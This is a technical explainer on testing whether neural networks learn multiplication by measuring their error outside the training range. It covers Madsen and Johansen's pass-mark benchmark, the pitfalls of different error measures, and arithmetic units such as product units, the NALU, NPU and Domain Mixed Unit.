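A network can imitate a product closely within its training range, so researchers find out whether it has learned to multiply by testing it on inputs from outside that range. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a training range and a test range that do not overlap, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 6.
2. Train the network on examples from the training range.
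3. Use fresh examples from the training range to choose settings and decide when to stop.
4. Measure the error on new examples from each range.
5. Repeat the training with many different seeds.

The in-range error shows whether the network fitted the product at all. If it didn't, a large out-of-range error adds little.

### The plane outside its training range

The running example needs no training for this test, because the plane 1.5(x1 + x2) − 2.25 is the best linear fit for inputs between 1 and 2. Its error at any point is exactly the interaction term ab, where a = x1 − 1.5 and b = x2 − 1.5.

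Since a and b are independent and have the same distribution, the root-mean-square error equals the average of a². In the training range, a runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and this average is 1/12, or 0.083. In the test range from 2 to 6, a runs from 0.5 to 4.5 and the average is 91/12, or 7.58, so the error is 91 times as large.

The variance of the product in the test range is 44.4 and the plane's mean squared error is 57.5, so

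R² = 1 − 57.5/44.4 ≈ −0.29,

compared with 0.98 in the training range. The negative value means the plane does worse than always answering 16, the average product in the test range. That is a demanding comparison, since a model trained on inputs from 1 to 2 has no way to know this average. Always answering 2.25, the average product in the training range, would score −4.25.

Correlation would not reveal the failure. Across the test range, the plane's predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the true products, because both rise with the inputs. But the predictions are far too small, averaging 9.75 instead of 16.

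The choice of ranges also affects the result. The table shows how well the best plane for each training range predicts a product of two inputs, using pairs of ranges from Madsen and Johansen's benchmark.

| Training range | Test range | Plane's R² in range | Plane's R² out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −6 to −2 and 2 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 0.857 | −1.23 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 2 | 0.982 | −0.89 |
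| 1 to 2 | 2 to 6 | 0.982 | −0.29 |
| 10 to 20 | 20 to 40 | 0.982 | −0.09 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 6 | 0.9997 | −0.17 |

For inputs from −2 to 2, the best-fitting plane is the constant zero, so a test within that range is enough to show that it doesn't match the product. The other ranges lie to one side of zero, and there the plane seems to fit well until the test inputs fall outside the training range.

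### A benchmark with a pass mark

In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) turned this kind of test into a benchmark with a definite pass mark. They generalized a task introduced by Trask and colleagues, who had not described the setup in detail.

Each input is a list of 100 numbers. The correct answer is S·T, where S and T are the sums of two partly overlapping blocks of 25 neighboring entries. The blocks stay in the same place during training and testing, but nothing in the input marks them. The network therefore has to find the relevant entries, add them up and multiply the two sums. Other versions of the task replace the multiplication with addition, subtraction or division. The default ranges are again 1 to 2 for training and 2 to 6 for testing.

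With the default ranges, a linear formula fits the training data even better than in the running example. Each sum averages 37.5 but has a standard deviation of only about 1.4, so the interaction accounts for less than 0.1% of the target's variance. In the test range, the sums average 100 and their product is about 10,000, but the linear formula that best fits the training data gives about 6,100.

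A run passes if its mean squared error on the test range is lower than that of a nearly perfect solution, which multiplies exactly but computes the sums with weights that are each off by ε = 10⁻⁵. Madsen and Johansen's 2020 paper gives an example in which the weight is 0.99999 for an entry inside the block and 0.00001 for an entry outside it. These weights make each sum about 0.002 too high and the product about 0.4 too high, an error of 0.004%. The linear formula's error of 3,900 is nearly 10,000 times as large as that 0.4.

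The small allowance is needed because computers round numbers, so even a correct solution has some error. Madsen and Johansen simulate a million examples to calculate the allowance separately for each setup, which keeps the pass mark equally strict when the numbers get larger.

Training uses 128 new random examples at each of 5 million steps, so overfitting to a small dataset cannot explain a failed run. The researchers evaluate the model every 1,000 steps and select the version with the lowest error on 10,000 examples from the training range. Whether the run passes depends on how that version performs on another 10,000 examples from the test range.

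They report the share of runs that pass, the first step at which a run passes, and how far the weights are from −1, 0 and 1, the values that exact addition and subtraction would normally use.

### Why average error misleads

Before this benchmark, researchers usually compared models by the mean squared error of a single run. Madsen and Johansen object that it is hard to tell how small this error must be for a solution to count as correct. A single run also doesn't show how much the result depends on the random seed.

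Averaging the error over seeds can also hide how often a model learns the product. Suppose 95 of 100 runs learn the exact product and the other five end with a mean squared error of 1,000,000. The average is 50,000. Another model whose runs all have an error of 10,000 has an average error five times lower, even though it never learned the product. The median can hide failed runs, because it is zero whether 51 runs succeed or all 100 do.

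A pass rate avoids both problems, and its uncertainty is easy to calculate. Madsen and Johansen use a standard 95% interval for proportions, due to Edwin Wilson. If none of n runs passes, the upper end of the interval is

1.96²/(n + 1.96²).

If every run fails, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 4% for 100 runs, 28% for ten and 56% for three. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds just over a quarter of the time.

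*A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021), a survey of units designed for arithmetic, compares how three research groups ran versions of this task. Madsen and Johansen used 100 seeds, and the other two groups used ten. Training lasted between 50,000 and 5 million steps, and the input ranges also differed. One group trained on inputs from −1 to 1 and tested on inputs from −4 to 4, so the test range contained the training range. The survey concludes that results from these setups are not directly comparable.

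Dividing the error by a baseline can also hide a failure. Trask and colleagues divided each model's mean squared error by that of an untrained network with random weights. The table shows the effect on two of their standard networks, trained to multiply two sums. CReLU is a variant of ReLU that keeps the positive and negative parts of each unit's weighted sum as separate outputs.

| Activation function and test | Mean squared error | Untrained network's error | Score |
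|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6), in range | 7.6 | 234 | 3.2% |
| ReLU6, out of range | 367 | 3,647 | 10.1% |
| CReLU, in range | 36.3 | 234 | 15.5% |
| CReLU, out of range | 198 | 3,647 | 5.4% |

The CReLU network's error is more than five times as large out of range, yet its score falls to about a third. This happens because an untrained network does much worse on larger numbers, so dividing by its error makes other errors look smaller, as Madsen and Johansen point out when discussing division.

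No single measure of error suits every product. Squared error depends mostly on the largest products. In the running example, the quarter of test pairs with both inputs above 4 contributes 69% of the plane's squared error. Relative error treats small and large products more equally, and for the plane it rises from 6% when both inputs are 2 to 56% when both are 6. But relative error becomes meaningless when the product is close to zero, as it often is for inputs between −2 and 2.

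R² depends on how much the target varies over the test range. The plane trained on inputs from 0 to 1 and the one trained on inputs from 1 to 2 have exactly the same mean squared error, 57.5, on their test ranges, but their R² values are −1.23 and −0.29.

Aguilar and colleagues divide the average error by the average size of the target, which avoids dividing by individual answers near zero. By this measure, the plane's error rises from 2.8% inside the training range to 39% outside it.

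### Why in-range data cannot settle the question

Better measures of in-range error would not remove the need for this test. For example,

x1·x2 + 10·ReLU(x1 − 2)

equals the product exactly whenever x1 is at most 2, but is 40 too high at x1 = 6. No amount of data from the range 1 to 2 can rule it out, even without noise.

Aguilar and colleagues also consider functions that differ slightly within the training range. Let ε_W be the root-mean-square difference between two candidate functions over the training inputs. Someone receives n examples of one of them, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the answers, and has to decide which function produced the data. Proposition 1 in their paper states that, for at least one of the two functions, the probability of choosing correctly is at most

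Φ(√n·ε_W / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The limit covers every method that uses only in-range data, including cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data to check predictions on it.

The formula has a geometric explanation. For a given set of inputs, each function predicts a list of n answers, and the best method picks the list closer to the data. It makes a mistake when noise pushes the data more than halfway from the true list toward the other. The two lists are about √n·ε_W apart, and the noise in that direction has standard deviation σ, which gives the formula. The inputs are also random, but the proof shows that this cannot raise the limit.

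The plane and the product in the running example differ by ε_W = 0.083 for inputs between 1 and 2, but by only 0.00083 for inputs between 1.1 and 1.2. With 150 examples and a noise level of 0.2, no method can choose correctly between them more than 99.5% of the time in the wider range, or more than 51% in the narrower one, which is barely better than a coin toss. Choosing correctly 95% of the time would take at least 63 examples in the wider range and about 620,000 in the narrower one.

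The proposition is informative only when √n·ε_W is small compared with the noise σ. With enough data the limit approaches 100%, and without noise the proposition rules out nothing. Madsen and Johansen's examples had no noise, so the proposition cannot explain why the units they compared failed on inputs between 1.1 and 1.2.

### A square against an exponential

Aguilar and colleagues tested the idea on the earlier pair of functions, x² and 4^(x−1), which nearly agree between 1 and 2. They trained several models on 150 examples from that range, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, and tested them on inputs from 2 to 10. The network had five hidden layers of 256 tanh units.

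They also fitted two simple regressions. One fits a straight line to log y against log x, which assumes that y is a constant times a power of x. The other fits a straight line to log y against x, which assumes that y is exponential in x. The table gives the errors, averaged over three seeds, when the data came from x².

| Model | In-range error | Out-of-range error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression that assumes a power of x | 1.0% | 3.2% |
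| Network given x | 1.2% | 85.1% |
| Network given log x and trained on log y | 1.4% | 83.3% |
| Regression that assumes an exponential | 3.2% | over 9,999% |

The first three models have nearly the same error inside the training range, but only one of them extrapolates. Taking logarithms made the target linear but did not help the network much.

On exponential data, the regression that assumes an exponential had an error of 1.1% inside the training range and 12.8% outside it. The network's errors were 1.4% and 100.0%. A model that always answers zero would also have an out-of-range error of 100%, and any model whose answers stay small will score about the same, because the largest exponential values dominate the average.

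This experiment does not illustrate Proposition 1, though. For x² and the exponential, ε_W is about 0.19, so with 150 examples the limit is practically 100%. The in-range errors of the two regressions, 1.0% and 3.2%, point to the right formula, but they cannot distinguish it from a flexible network that fits the same data about as well. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their simple experiments fall outside the conditions where the proposition is informative.

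In another of their experiments, the wrong model had the lower in-range error. They trained networks on a periodic function and gave the networks sines and cosines of the inputs. When these had the correct frequency, the error was 0.008 both in and out of range. A frequency 10% too low reduced the in-range error to 0.004 but raised the out-of-range error to 0.258.

### Testing just past the boundary

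Even data from a narrow strip beyond the training range can help to choose between models, because functions that nearly agree within the range may diverge quickly outside it. In the running example, the plane and the product differ by 0.083 on average within the training range but by 0.36 when both inputs lie between 2 and 2.2. With the same noise of 0.2, four examples from this strip are enough to choose correctly 95% of the time.

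Aguilar and colleagues compared this method with cross-validation on sin(x). They fitted four regressions to 200 noisy points between −π and 0. One used sine and cosine, two used polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and one used x alone. Cross-validation on the training data selected the sine and cosine model in 244 of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the rest. Selection by error on 100 points between 0 and π gave the sine and cosine model in all 300.

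But this strip was as wide as the training range itself. The researchers also tried narrower strips with noisy points, which gave the following accuracies:

| Width of strip, as a share of the training range | 10 points | 25 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 57% | 68% | 66% |
| 2.5% | 65% | 69% | 78% |
| 5.1% | 77% | 82% | 90% |
| 20.4% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A strip narrower than about 5% of the training range did worse than cross-validation, which needs no data from outside that range. The researchers had calculated that 0.5% would be wide enough for the models to differ as much in the strip as in the training range, but this was too narrow because the calculation ignores noise and the number of points.

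A better guide is √n_V·Δ/σ, where n_V is the number of points in the strip and Δ is the root-mean-square difference, within the strip, between the right model and the closest competing model. Across 144 combinations of width, number of points and noise, validating on the strip beat cross-validation in all 71 cases where this value was at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73.

Once researchers have used the strip to choose a model, it is no longer unseen data, so the final test needs a third range. Aguilar and colleagues used π to 3π.

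The same applies to any decision that uses the test range. If a researcher tries 20 learning rates and reports the one with the lowest error on inputs from 2 to 6, they have used those inputs to select the model. The model may suit that range without extrapolating any further. Choosing the stopping point this way is especially tempting because out-of-range error can vary during training while in-range error hardly changes. In Madsen and Johansen's setup, each run is evaluated 5,000 times. Their strict pass mark makes it unlikely that a model will pass by chance, but reporting the lowest of 5,000 ordinary error scores could make a model look much more accurate than it is.

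### What a failure shows

A model that fits the training range but gives wrong answers in the test range has not learned to multiply. This failure has at least three possible causes, and the test alone does not show which one applies.

The network may be unable to represent the product over the test range. This was true of the ReLU networks in Madsen and Johansen's 2020 comparison, which failed the multiplication task in all 100 runs. Like the other models, they had only two hidden units by default, far too few to approximate a product to within 0.004%. The result is a fair baseline for small arithmetic units, but it doesn't show what a larger standard network would learn.

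Gradient descent may also fail to find a solution that the network can represent. In the same comparison, a linear network passed the addition task in all 100 runs but the subtraction task in only seven. It can represent both operations exactly, and it received hundreds of millions of noise-free examples of each, so the training process probably caused the failures. The failure that Trask and colleagues reported with the identity function is another example.

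Finally, the training data may not contain enough information to identify the product if it is noisy, covers a narrow range, or has inputs that always vary together. For example, if x1 and x2 were equal in every training example, x1·x2 and x1² would fit the data equally well.

Further experiments can separate these causes. Setting the weights by hand shows whether the network can represent the product. Starting training close to that solution shows whether gradient descent stays there. Training on a wider range shows whether the original range contained too little information.

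*A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* notes that the 100-number benchmark combines selecting inputs, performing an operation and training through two layers, so it is hard to tell which part caused a failure. It proposes a simpler task with one unit, two inputs and one operation, tested on several pairs of training and test ranges.

### What a success shows

Passing on one test range is strong evidence against the plane and similar imitations, but it doesn't prove that a unit multiplies. A unit that computes |x1|·|x2| gives exact answers for all positive numbers, so it passes when the test range is 2 to 6. For −2 and 3, it returns 6 instead of −6. Madsen and Johansen's range from −2 to 2, with test inputs on both sides of zero, would catch this mistake.

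A model can also be accurate up to some limit and fail beyond it, as Adcock and colleagues' specially built tanh networks do. Testing on several ranges, including some much larger than the training range, makes such a limit easier to find but cannot rule one out.

For a small unit, the weights can be stronger evidence than any number of test examples. If they match the formula for multiplication exactly, the unit is correct for every input, apart from rounding. But irregular weights do not prove that the function is wrong. In Madsen and Johansen's addition task, the linear networks passed every time, although some of their weights were far from −1, 0 and 1. One layer can halve a number and the next can double it, which leaves the answer unchanged.

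### Is extrapolation a fair test?

In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) object that extrapolation has no correct answer without assumptions, because so many functions fit the same training data. A ReLU network that continues the product in a straight line outside the training range contradicts none of its training examples, so the data alone don't make it more wrong than a model that continues with x1·x2.

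Assuming that the function is smooth doesn't solve the problem. Aguilar and colleagues give the example of sin(x) and a degree-9 polynomial that approximates it. Both are smooth and simple, and between −π and π they differ by only about 0.2% of the sine's typical size. Between π and 3π, the root-mean-square difference is about 230, although the sine never exceeds 1. Smoothness helps with predictions between training points because nearby inputs must have similar outputs, but it barely constrains outputs far from those points.

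Dakhmouche and Gorji suggest preferring simple functions. They consider functions with an explicit formula and measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to write down a differential equation the function satisfies. This measure would favor a product over the same product with an extra bend at 2. It is less helpful for choosing between x² and the exponential 4^(x−1), because their equations, (y′)² = 4y and y′ = 1.386·y, are about equally short.

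Examples from a limited range can't prove which function is correct outside it, but the range test doesn't depend on such proof. The researcher chooses the product as the target in advance, then tests whether a given network and training method tend to continue the examples that way. A failure means that the network's built-in tendencies differ from multiplication, not that it used its data badly. Someone who wants products outside the training range has to supply the missing assumption through more data, different inputs or a unit that multiplies.

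## Multiplying by adding logarithms

For positive numbers, log(x1·x2) = log x1 + log x2. A model that receives logarithms can therefore multiply by adding them and taking the exponential of the sum. The same method handles powers and ratios, because log(x1^p/x2^q) = p·log x1 − q·log x2. Some researchers take logarithms of the data before training an ordinary model, while others build the logarithm and exponential into a unit inside the network.

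### Logarithms as inputs

Kepler's third law makes a good test because it is a product of powers. It gives the time T that a planet takes to orbit its star:

T = a^1.5 · M^(−0.5).

Here T is in years, a is the planet's average distance from its star in astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and M is the star's mass relative to the Sun's. In logarithms, the law is a weighted sum:

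log T = 1.5·log a − 0.5·log M.

Aguilar and colleagues fitted several models to real planets from the NASA Exoplanet Archive. They trained on 1,881 planets less than 0.5 AU from their stars and tested on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 AU away. The table compares linear regression with their usual tanh network, with errors given as fractions of the average orbital period.

| Inputs | Regression, in range | Regression, out of range | Network, in range | Network, out of range |
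|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and M | 26.0% | 63.1% | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a only | 16.4% | 21.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| log a and M | 7.6% | 14.1% | 4.7% | 58.2% |
| a and log M | 83.1% | over 9,999% | 12.3% | 86.1% |
| log a and log M | 4.2% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 60.9% |

With the logarithms of both mass and distance as inputs, the regression extrapolated almost perfectly and gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. With the same inputs, the network fitted about as well within the training range, but its error outside that range was 60.9%. The regression did far worse with the logarithm of mass but untransformed distance than with no logarithms.

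Taking logarithms turns the law into a sum, but the network still fails because the test inputs remain outside the training range. Log a never exceeds −0.69 in training but reaches 3.0 in the test, so the network still has to extrapolate. Linear regression extrapolates this linear target correctly because it can only represent a plane. The network can represent many other shapes that fit the training data, and Aguilar and colleagues attribute such failures to the network not exploiting the linearity. Its tanh units probably worsen the extrapolation by leveling off, as they did on the identity function.

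A ReLU network would continue in a straight line beyond the training range, but the line would need an accurate slope, because a slope in log space becomes an exponent in the original units. Suppose a model predicts log T correctly up to 0.5 AU and then continues with a slope of 1.3 in log a instead of 1.5. At 20 AU, its predicted period is too short by a factor of 40^0.2, or about 2.1.

Even supplying the product as an input may not be enough. In the chemistry experiment, the target contains x1·x2, and Aguilar and colleagues gave the models that product as an input. Linear regression then had no error inside or outside the training range, but the network's out-of-range error fell only from 24.4% to 16.9%.

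Logarithms would not have helped the regression in that experiment, because its target is a sum of terms and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. They simplify a target only when it is a single product of powers and all the values are positive.

### Product units

Richard Durbin and David Rumelhart introduced the product unit in 1989. It computes

y = x1^w1 · x2^w2 · … · xn^wn = exp(w1·log x1 + w2·log x2 + … + wn·log xn).

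A product unit's weights are exponents, and gradient descent adjusts them like any other weights. A weight of 1 multiplies by the input, −1 divides by it, 0 leaves it out and 0.5 takes its square root. One product unit can multiply 20 positive inputs, while a standard network with one hidden layer, of the kind Rolnick and Tegmark studied, needs more than a million units to do so. A product unit's output can also grow faster than a straight line, so the growth bound on standard networks doesn't apply to it.

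In the running example, a product unit with both weights equal to 1 computes the product exactly for all positive inputs. It still extrapolates well when the weights are slightly wrong. If both are 0.99, the output is 0.8% too low at x1 = x2 = 1.5 and 3.5% too low at x1 = x2 = 6. At the second point, the best plane is 56% too low.

### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

Trask and colleagues combined a product unit with an adding unit in their Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU). It has three steps:

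- addition: a = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn
- multiplication: m = exp(w1·log(|x1| + ε) + … + wn·log(|xn| + ε))
- output: y = g·a + (1 − g)·m

The absolute values and the small constant ε keep the logarithms defined when an input is negative or zero. The unit uses a gate g, a number between 0 and 1, to choose between the two results. It computes the gate as g = σ(G1·x1 + … + Gn·xn), where σ is the logistic sigmoid and the G's are learned weights.

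Exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division only need weights of −1, 0 and 1. To encourage these values, the NALU builds each weight from two adjustable numbers, u and v:

w = tanh(u)·σ(v).

The weight w always lies between −1 and 1. When v is very negative, w is close to 0. When v is large and positive and u is large in magnitude, w is close to 1 or −1. The slopes of tanh and σ are small at these extremes, so a weight that reaches one of these values tends to stay near it.

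For example, if the inputs are 3 and 5 and u = v = 6 for both, then w = 0.9975, so a is 7.98 and m is 14.90. If both gate weights are −0.5, g = σ(−4) = 0.018 and the output is about 14.8, close to the correct 15. For inputs of 30 and 50, the gate is practically zero and the output is 1,473 instead of 1,500.

Greater precision takes a long time to learn. To bring w within 0.00001 of 1, v has to reach about 11.5. The slope of σ is also about 0.00001 there, so the gradient for v is almost zero.

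The NALU did very well in its first tests. When Trask and colleagues trained it to multiply two sums, its error rounded to 0.0% of an untrained network's error, both inside and outside the training range. They also trained networks to convert phrases such as "five hundred and fifteen" into numbers, using 169 examples between 0 and 1,000. On new phrases from the same range, a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, was off by an average of 29.4. With a NALU as its last layer, it was off by 0.41.

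Success depended heavily on the random seed. Madsen and Johansen trained 100 NALU networks on (x1 + x2)·(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4), and only 26 succeeded. When they removed the gate and used an adding layer followed by a multiplying layer, 13 of 100 succeeded.

### Why NALUs fail

The most obvious defect is that the multiplying half receives only |x|, so it ignores signs and gives 15 for −3 times 5. The gate's formula also has no constant term, so reversing the sign of every input turns g into 1 − g, and a unit that multiplies when its inputs are positive adds when they are negative. With the weights in the example above, inputs of −3 and −5 give about −7.6 instead of 15.

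Inputs near zero can stop the unit from learning. The gradient of m with respect to w_i is m·log(|x_i| + ε). If one input is close to zero and has a positive weight, m is also close to zero, and the gradients for all the other weights almost vanish. Heim, Pevný and Šmídl (2020) demonstrate this in *Neural Power Units* with a similar unit that had to return x1 and ignore x2. With x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 0.05, the gradient was almost zero wherever the weight on x2 exceeded 0.75. A unit that starts in this region has almost no gradient to guide that weight to its correct value of 0.

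Negative weights cause the opposite problem. They let the unit divide, which makes multiplication harder to learn because dividing by a small number gives a huge one. Madsen and Johansen illustrate this with the same four-input task and x = (1, 1.2, 1.8, 2), where the correct answer is 2.2 × 6 = 13.2. Suppose the adding layer's weights are only 0.01, so it outputs 0.022 and 0.06. If the multiplying unit's weights are both −1, it outputs 1/(0.022 × 0.06), or about 758. Madsen and Johansen found that outputs can explode even when ε is as large as 0.1 and the weight is only slightly negative.

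There are also no good starting weights for the multiplying half. Training usually works best when a unit's outputs average zero at the start, but an exponential is always positive. Madsen and Johansen estimate the average starting output as

(1 + ½·V·L²)^n,

where V is the variance of the starting weights, n is the number of inputs and L is log(|average input| + ε). With 100 inputs that average zero, V = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 16 billion.

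The NALU's formula for its weights creates another difficulty. For the starting weights to favor neither multiplication nor division, tanh(u) must average zero. But tanh(u) also multiplies the gradient for v, so the expected gradient for v is zero at the start.

Finally, the gate often selects the wrong operation. Madsen and Johansen observed that both halves fit the data early in training, and the gate then settled on one of them almost at random. If it settles on the wrong half, the right one receives no useful gradient. The problem grows quickly with the number of outputs. If each gate had an even chance of being right, ten gates would all be right in only about 1 in 1,000 runs.

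In the running example, where inputs are between 1 and 2, 0.76·(x1 + x2) explains 74% of the product's variance. The adding half may well fit better than the multiplying half early in training, when the multiplying half is still inaccurate.

### Restoring signs and ignoring irrelevant inputs

Schlör, Ring and Hotho tried to fix the NALU in 2020 with an improved version, the iNALU. According to Heim and colleagues, the iNALU uses separate weights for addition and multiplication and limits the size of weights and gradients. It also restores the sign of the product, and training restarts from new random weights if the loss stops improving.

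Heim and colleagues' Neural Power Unit (NPU) drops the gate between addition and multiplication and recovers the sign with complex numbers. These include i, the square root of −1, and give every negative number a logarithm. For example, log(−3) = log 3 + iπ. The unit applies the product-unit formula to these logarithms and keeps the real part of the result. In the simpler version, called the RealNPU, the weights are real and the output is

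y = |x1|^w1 · … · |xn|^wn · cos(π·s),

where s is the sum of the weights on the negative inputs. For −3 and 5 with weights of 1, the cosine is cos(π) = −1 and the output is −15. For −3 and −5, it is cos(2π) = 1 and the output is 15. The full NPU has complex weights, which may help training escape regions with little gradient.

The NPU also gives each input x a relevance gate r between 0 and 1, and replaces |x| with r·(|x| + ε) + (1 − r). When r is 0, the input becomes 1, which has no effect on a product. This prevents an irrelevant input near zero from blocking the gradient for the others.

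Heim and colleagues tested these units on a version of the 100-number task in which each sum has 50 entries. The training inputs lay between −1 and 1 and the test inputs between −4 and 4, the overlapping ranges mentioned earlier. In this test, the correct products have a variance of more than 70,000. The table gives the median squared error over ten runs.

| Unit | Median squared error on products |
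|---|---|
| RealNPU | 3.1 |
| NPU | 4.3 |
| NPU without relevance gates | 3,750 |
| NALU | 2.9 × 10^83 |

Relevance gates reduced the error almost a thousandfold, while the NALU's enormous error is what one would expect if negative powers had exploded.

In a smaller experiment, each model was trained to compute x + y, x·y, x/y and √x at the same time from inputs between 0.1 and 2. The test inputs for the product ranged from about −4 to 4. The median error on the product was 4.55 for the NALU, 3.45 for the iNALU and 3.55 for a standard network, compared with 0.37 for the NPU and 0.07 for the RealNPU.

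Because the weights are exponents, researchers can also read the formula behind the data from a trained unit. Heim and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which the rate of new infections was proportional to the square root of the number of infectious people times the square root of the number of susceptible people. The best RealNPU learned exponents of 0.62 and 0.57, while the correct value for both was 0.5. Most RealNPU runs had trouble converging on this task, and the full NPU was more reliable.

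### Learning to divide

Division is harder for these units to learn because it needs negative powers, which make training unstable. In *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) trained single units to take ten numbers as input and divide one of them by another. They used nine training ranges, each with a separate test range and 25 seeds.

They first improved the RealNPU by keeping its weights between −1 and 1, starting them closer to zero and penalizing values other than −1, 0 and 1. The improved unit succeeded in 85.3% of runs, which they report as a 15.1% improvement over the original.

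They also designed two new units. The Neural Reciprocal Unit still uses a weight of −1 to mean division. It learned every range with two inputs, but with ten inputs it failed in every run on negative ranges. The Neural Multiplicative Reciprocal Unit avoids negative weights by adding the reciprocal 1/x of each input to the list, so that dividing by a number becomes multiplying by its reciprocal. It then only has to select the right entries, using weights between 0 and 1. This unit succeeded in 91.6% of runs.

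Mixed signs remained difficult for the improved RealNPU, which succeeded in 64% of runs with just two inputs between −2 and 2. Keeping the inputs away from zero did not solve the problem when one was positive and the other negative. One plausible reason is that cos(πw) is −1 for both w = 1 and w = −1, so the unit can multiply by an input when it should divide by it and still get the sign right.

On wider ranges, with ten inputs between −50 and 50 or between −100 and 100, all three units failed in every run. The reciprocal inputs also create many equivalent solutions, because selecting both x and 1/x leaves the answer unchanged. A correct unit may therefore have weights that are hard to interpret.

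### A perfect score with a fixed selector

*The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) reports a unit that learned the correct operation in all 900 runs, with 25 seeds for each combination of the four arithmetic operations and nine training ranges. The table gives the success rates for multiplying two numbers. Curry took the other units' results from the benchmark in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*.

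| Training range | NALU | iNALU | RealNPU | Domain Mixed Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to −10 | 52% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| −2 to −1 | 12% | 68% | 0% | 100% |
| −1.2 to −1.1 | 0% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| −2 to 2 | 0% | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 60% | 4% | 12% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 10 to 20 | 84% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

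The Domain Mixed Unit also computes a sum and a product and uses a learned gate to choose between them, but the gate mixes their logarithms. For 3 and 5, an equal mix gives √(8 × 15), or about 11. Mixing the logarithms keeps a very large product from dominating the result. The unit handles signs separately, using a cosine for products.

The Domain Mixed Unit had a major advantage over the other units when it achieved its perfect score. Curry fixed the weights that select its inputs at the correct values, which are 1 and 1 for addition and multiplication, and 1 and −1 for subtraction and division. Training only had to set the two numbers in the gate, while the other units had to learn their weights as well. The Domain Mixed Unit succeeded much less often when Curry had it learn its input-selecting weights too.

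For products of numbers between −0.2 and −0.1, training could stall with the gate mixing about 20% addition and 80% multiplication, which approximated the product well. Curry had to sharpen the gate to prevent this.

The iNALU learned multiplication in all 25 runs on five ranges, but in only one run between 0.1 and 0.2. It did much worse in Heim and colleagues' experiment, but there it had to learn four operations at once. It also succeeded in every run between 1.1 and 1.2, the range where every unit in Madsen and Johansen's 100-number comparison failed. A unit can therefore learn a product from a narrow range when it doesn't also have to find and add up the right inputs.

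### Product units inside larger networks

Recent work places product units inside larger networks for ordinary prediction problems. *Modeling Nonlinear Feature Interactions with Product-Unit Residual Networks* (Li, Jaekel and Dellen, 2026) adds the output of a layer of product units to that layer's input. This residual connection preserves the original signal if the products are not useful. The real-valued version converts each weighted sum z into ReLU(z) + 1, which is never below 1, so the logarithms are always defined. Another version uses complex values and complex weights.

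In the first experiments, the complex product-unit network did modestly better than a standard network on three datasets. The advantage was larger when data were scarce. With 5% of the training data on concrete strength, its mean squared error was 0.298, compared with 0.420 for the standard network.

A longer study by the same researchers, *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more tasks and includes a complex-valued standard network as a second baseline. The table gives root-mean-square errors in each task's own units. The first task, Friedman 1, is a synthetic formula that contains 10·sin(π·x1·x2).

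| Task | Test examples | Standard network | Complex standard network | Complex product-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman 1 | random | 0.170 | 0.186 | 0.078 |
| Heating needs of buildings | random | 0.592 | 0.618 | 0.512 |
| California house prices | random | 0.518 | 0.522 | 0.515 |
| Fuel economy of cars | random | 2.85 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Concrete strength | random | 5.43 | 5.56 | 5.58 |
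| Resistance of yachts | random | 0.986 | 1.096 | 1.085 |
| x1x2 + x3x4 | random | 0.044 | – | 0.039 |
| x1x2x3 + x4x5x6x7 | random | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.080 |
| Bicycle rentals | later dates | 99.8 | 98.3 | 82.4 |
| Parkinson's symptom scores | later recordings | 4.52 | 4.16 | 4.18 |

Product units helped most with long products. The two synthetic tasks with explicit products used inputs between −1 and 1 and added 20 irrelevant inputs. The standard network explained about 99% of the variance for x1x2 + x3x4, but only about 63% for the sum of a three-factor and a four-factor product, compared with 87% for the product-unit network. A model that learned the three-factor product perfectly but none of the four-factor product would have an error of about 0.11. The product-unit network's error was lower, so it must have learned part of the four-factor product.

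The gains were less consistent on real data. A standard network had a lower error on concrete strength and yacht resistance. On the Parkinson's data, a standard network with complex weights did as well as the product-unit network, so the complex weights may explain the improvement there.

None of these experiments tests extrapolation to larger inputs. Random splits draw the training and test examples from the same distribution. The bicycle and Parkinson's experiments test on later data, which is harder, but they do not put the training and test inputs in separate ranges. Li and colleagues also cite work that uses product units to extrapolate functions and predict the masses of atomic nuclei.

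The real-valued network could in principle pass a range test. If the weighted sum for each input x is z = x − 1, then ReLU(z) + 1 equals x for every x of at least 1, and a product unit with weights of 1 returns exactly x1·x2. The experiments do not test whether gradient descent would find these weights from inputs between 1 and 2.

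## Units that multiply their inputs directly

Multiplying the inputs directly avoids the problems logarithms have with zeros and negative numbers. The simplest way is to compute the product before training and give it to the model as an extra input. If nobody knows which inputs to multiply, the network can include units that multiply, and training adjusts the values that go into them.

### The product as an input

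In Aguilar and colleagues' chemistry experiment, supplying x1·x2 as an input removed the linear regression's error, but it lowered the standard network's out-of-range error only from 24.4% to 16.9%. The network's in-range error rose from 0.5% to 1.4%.

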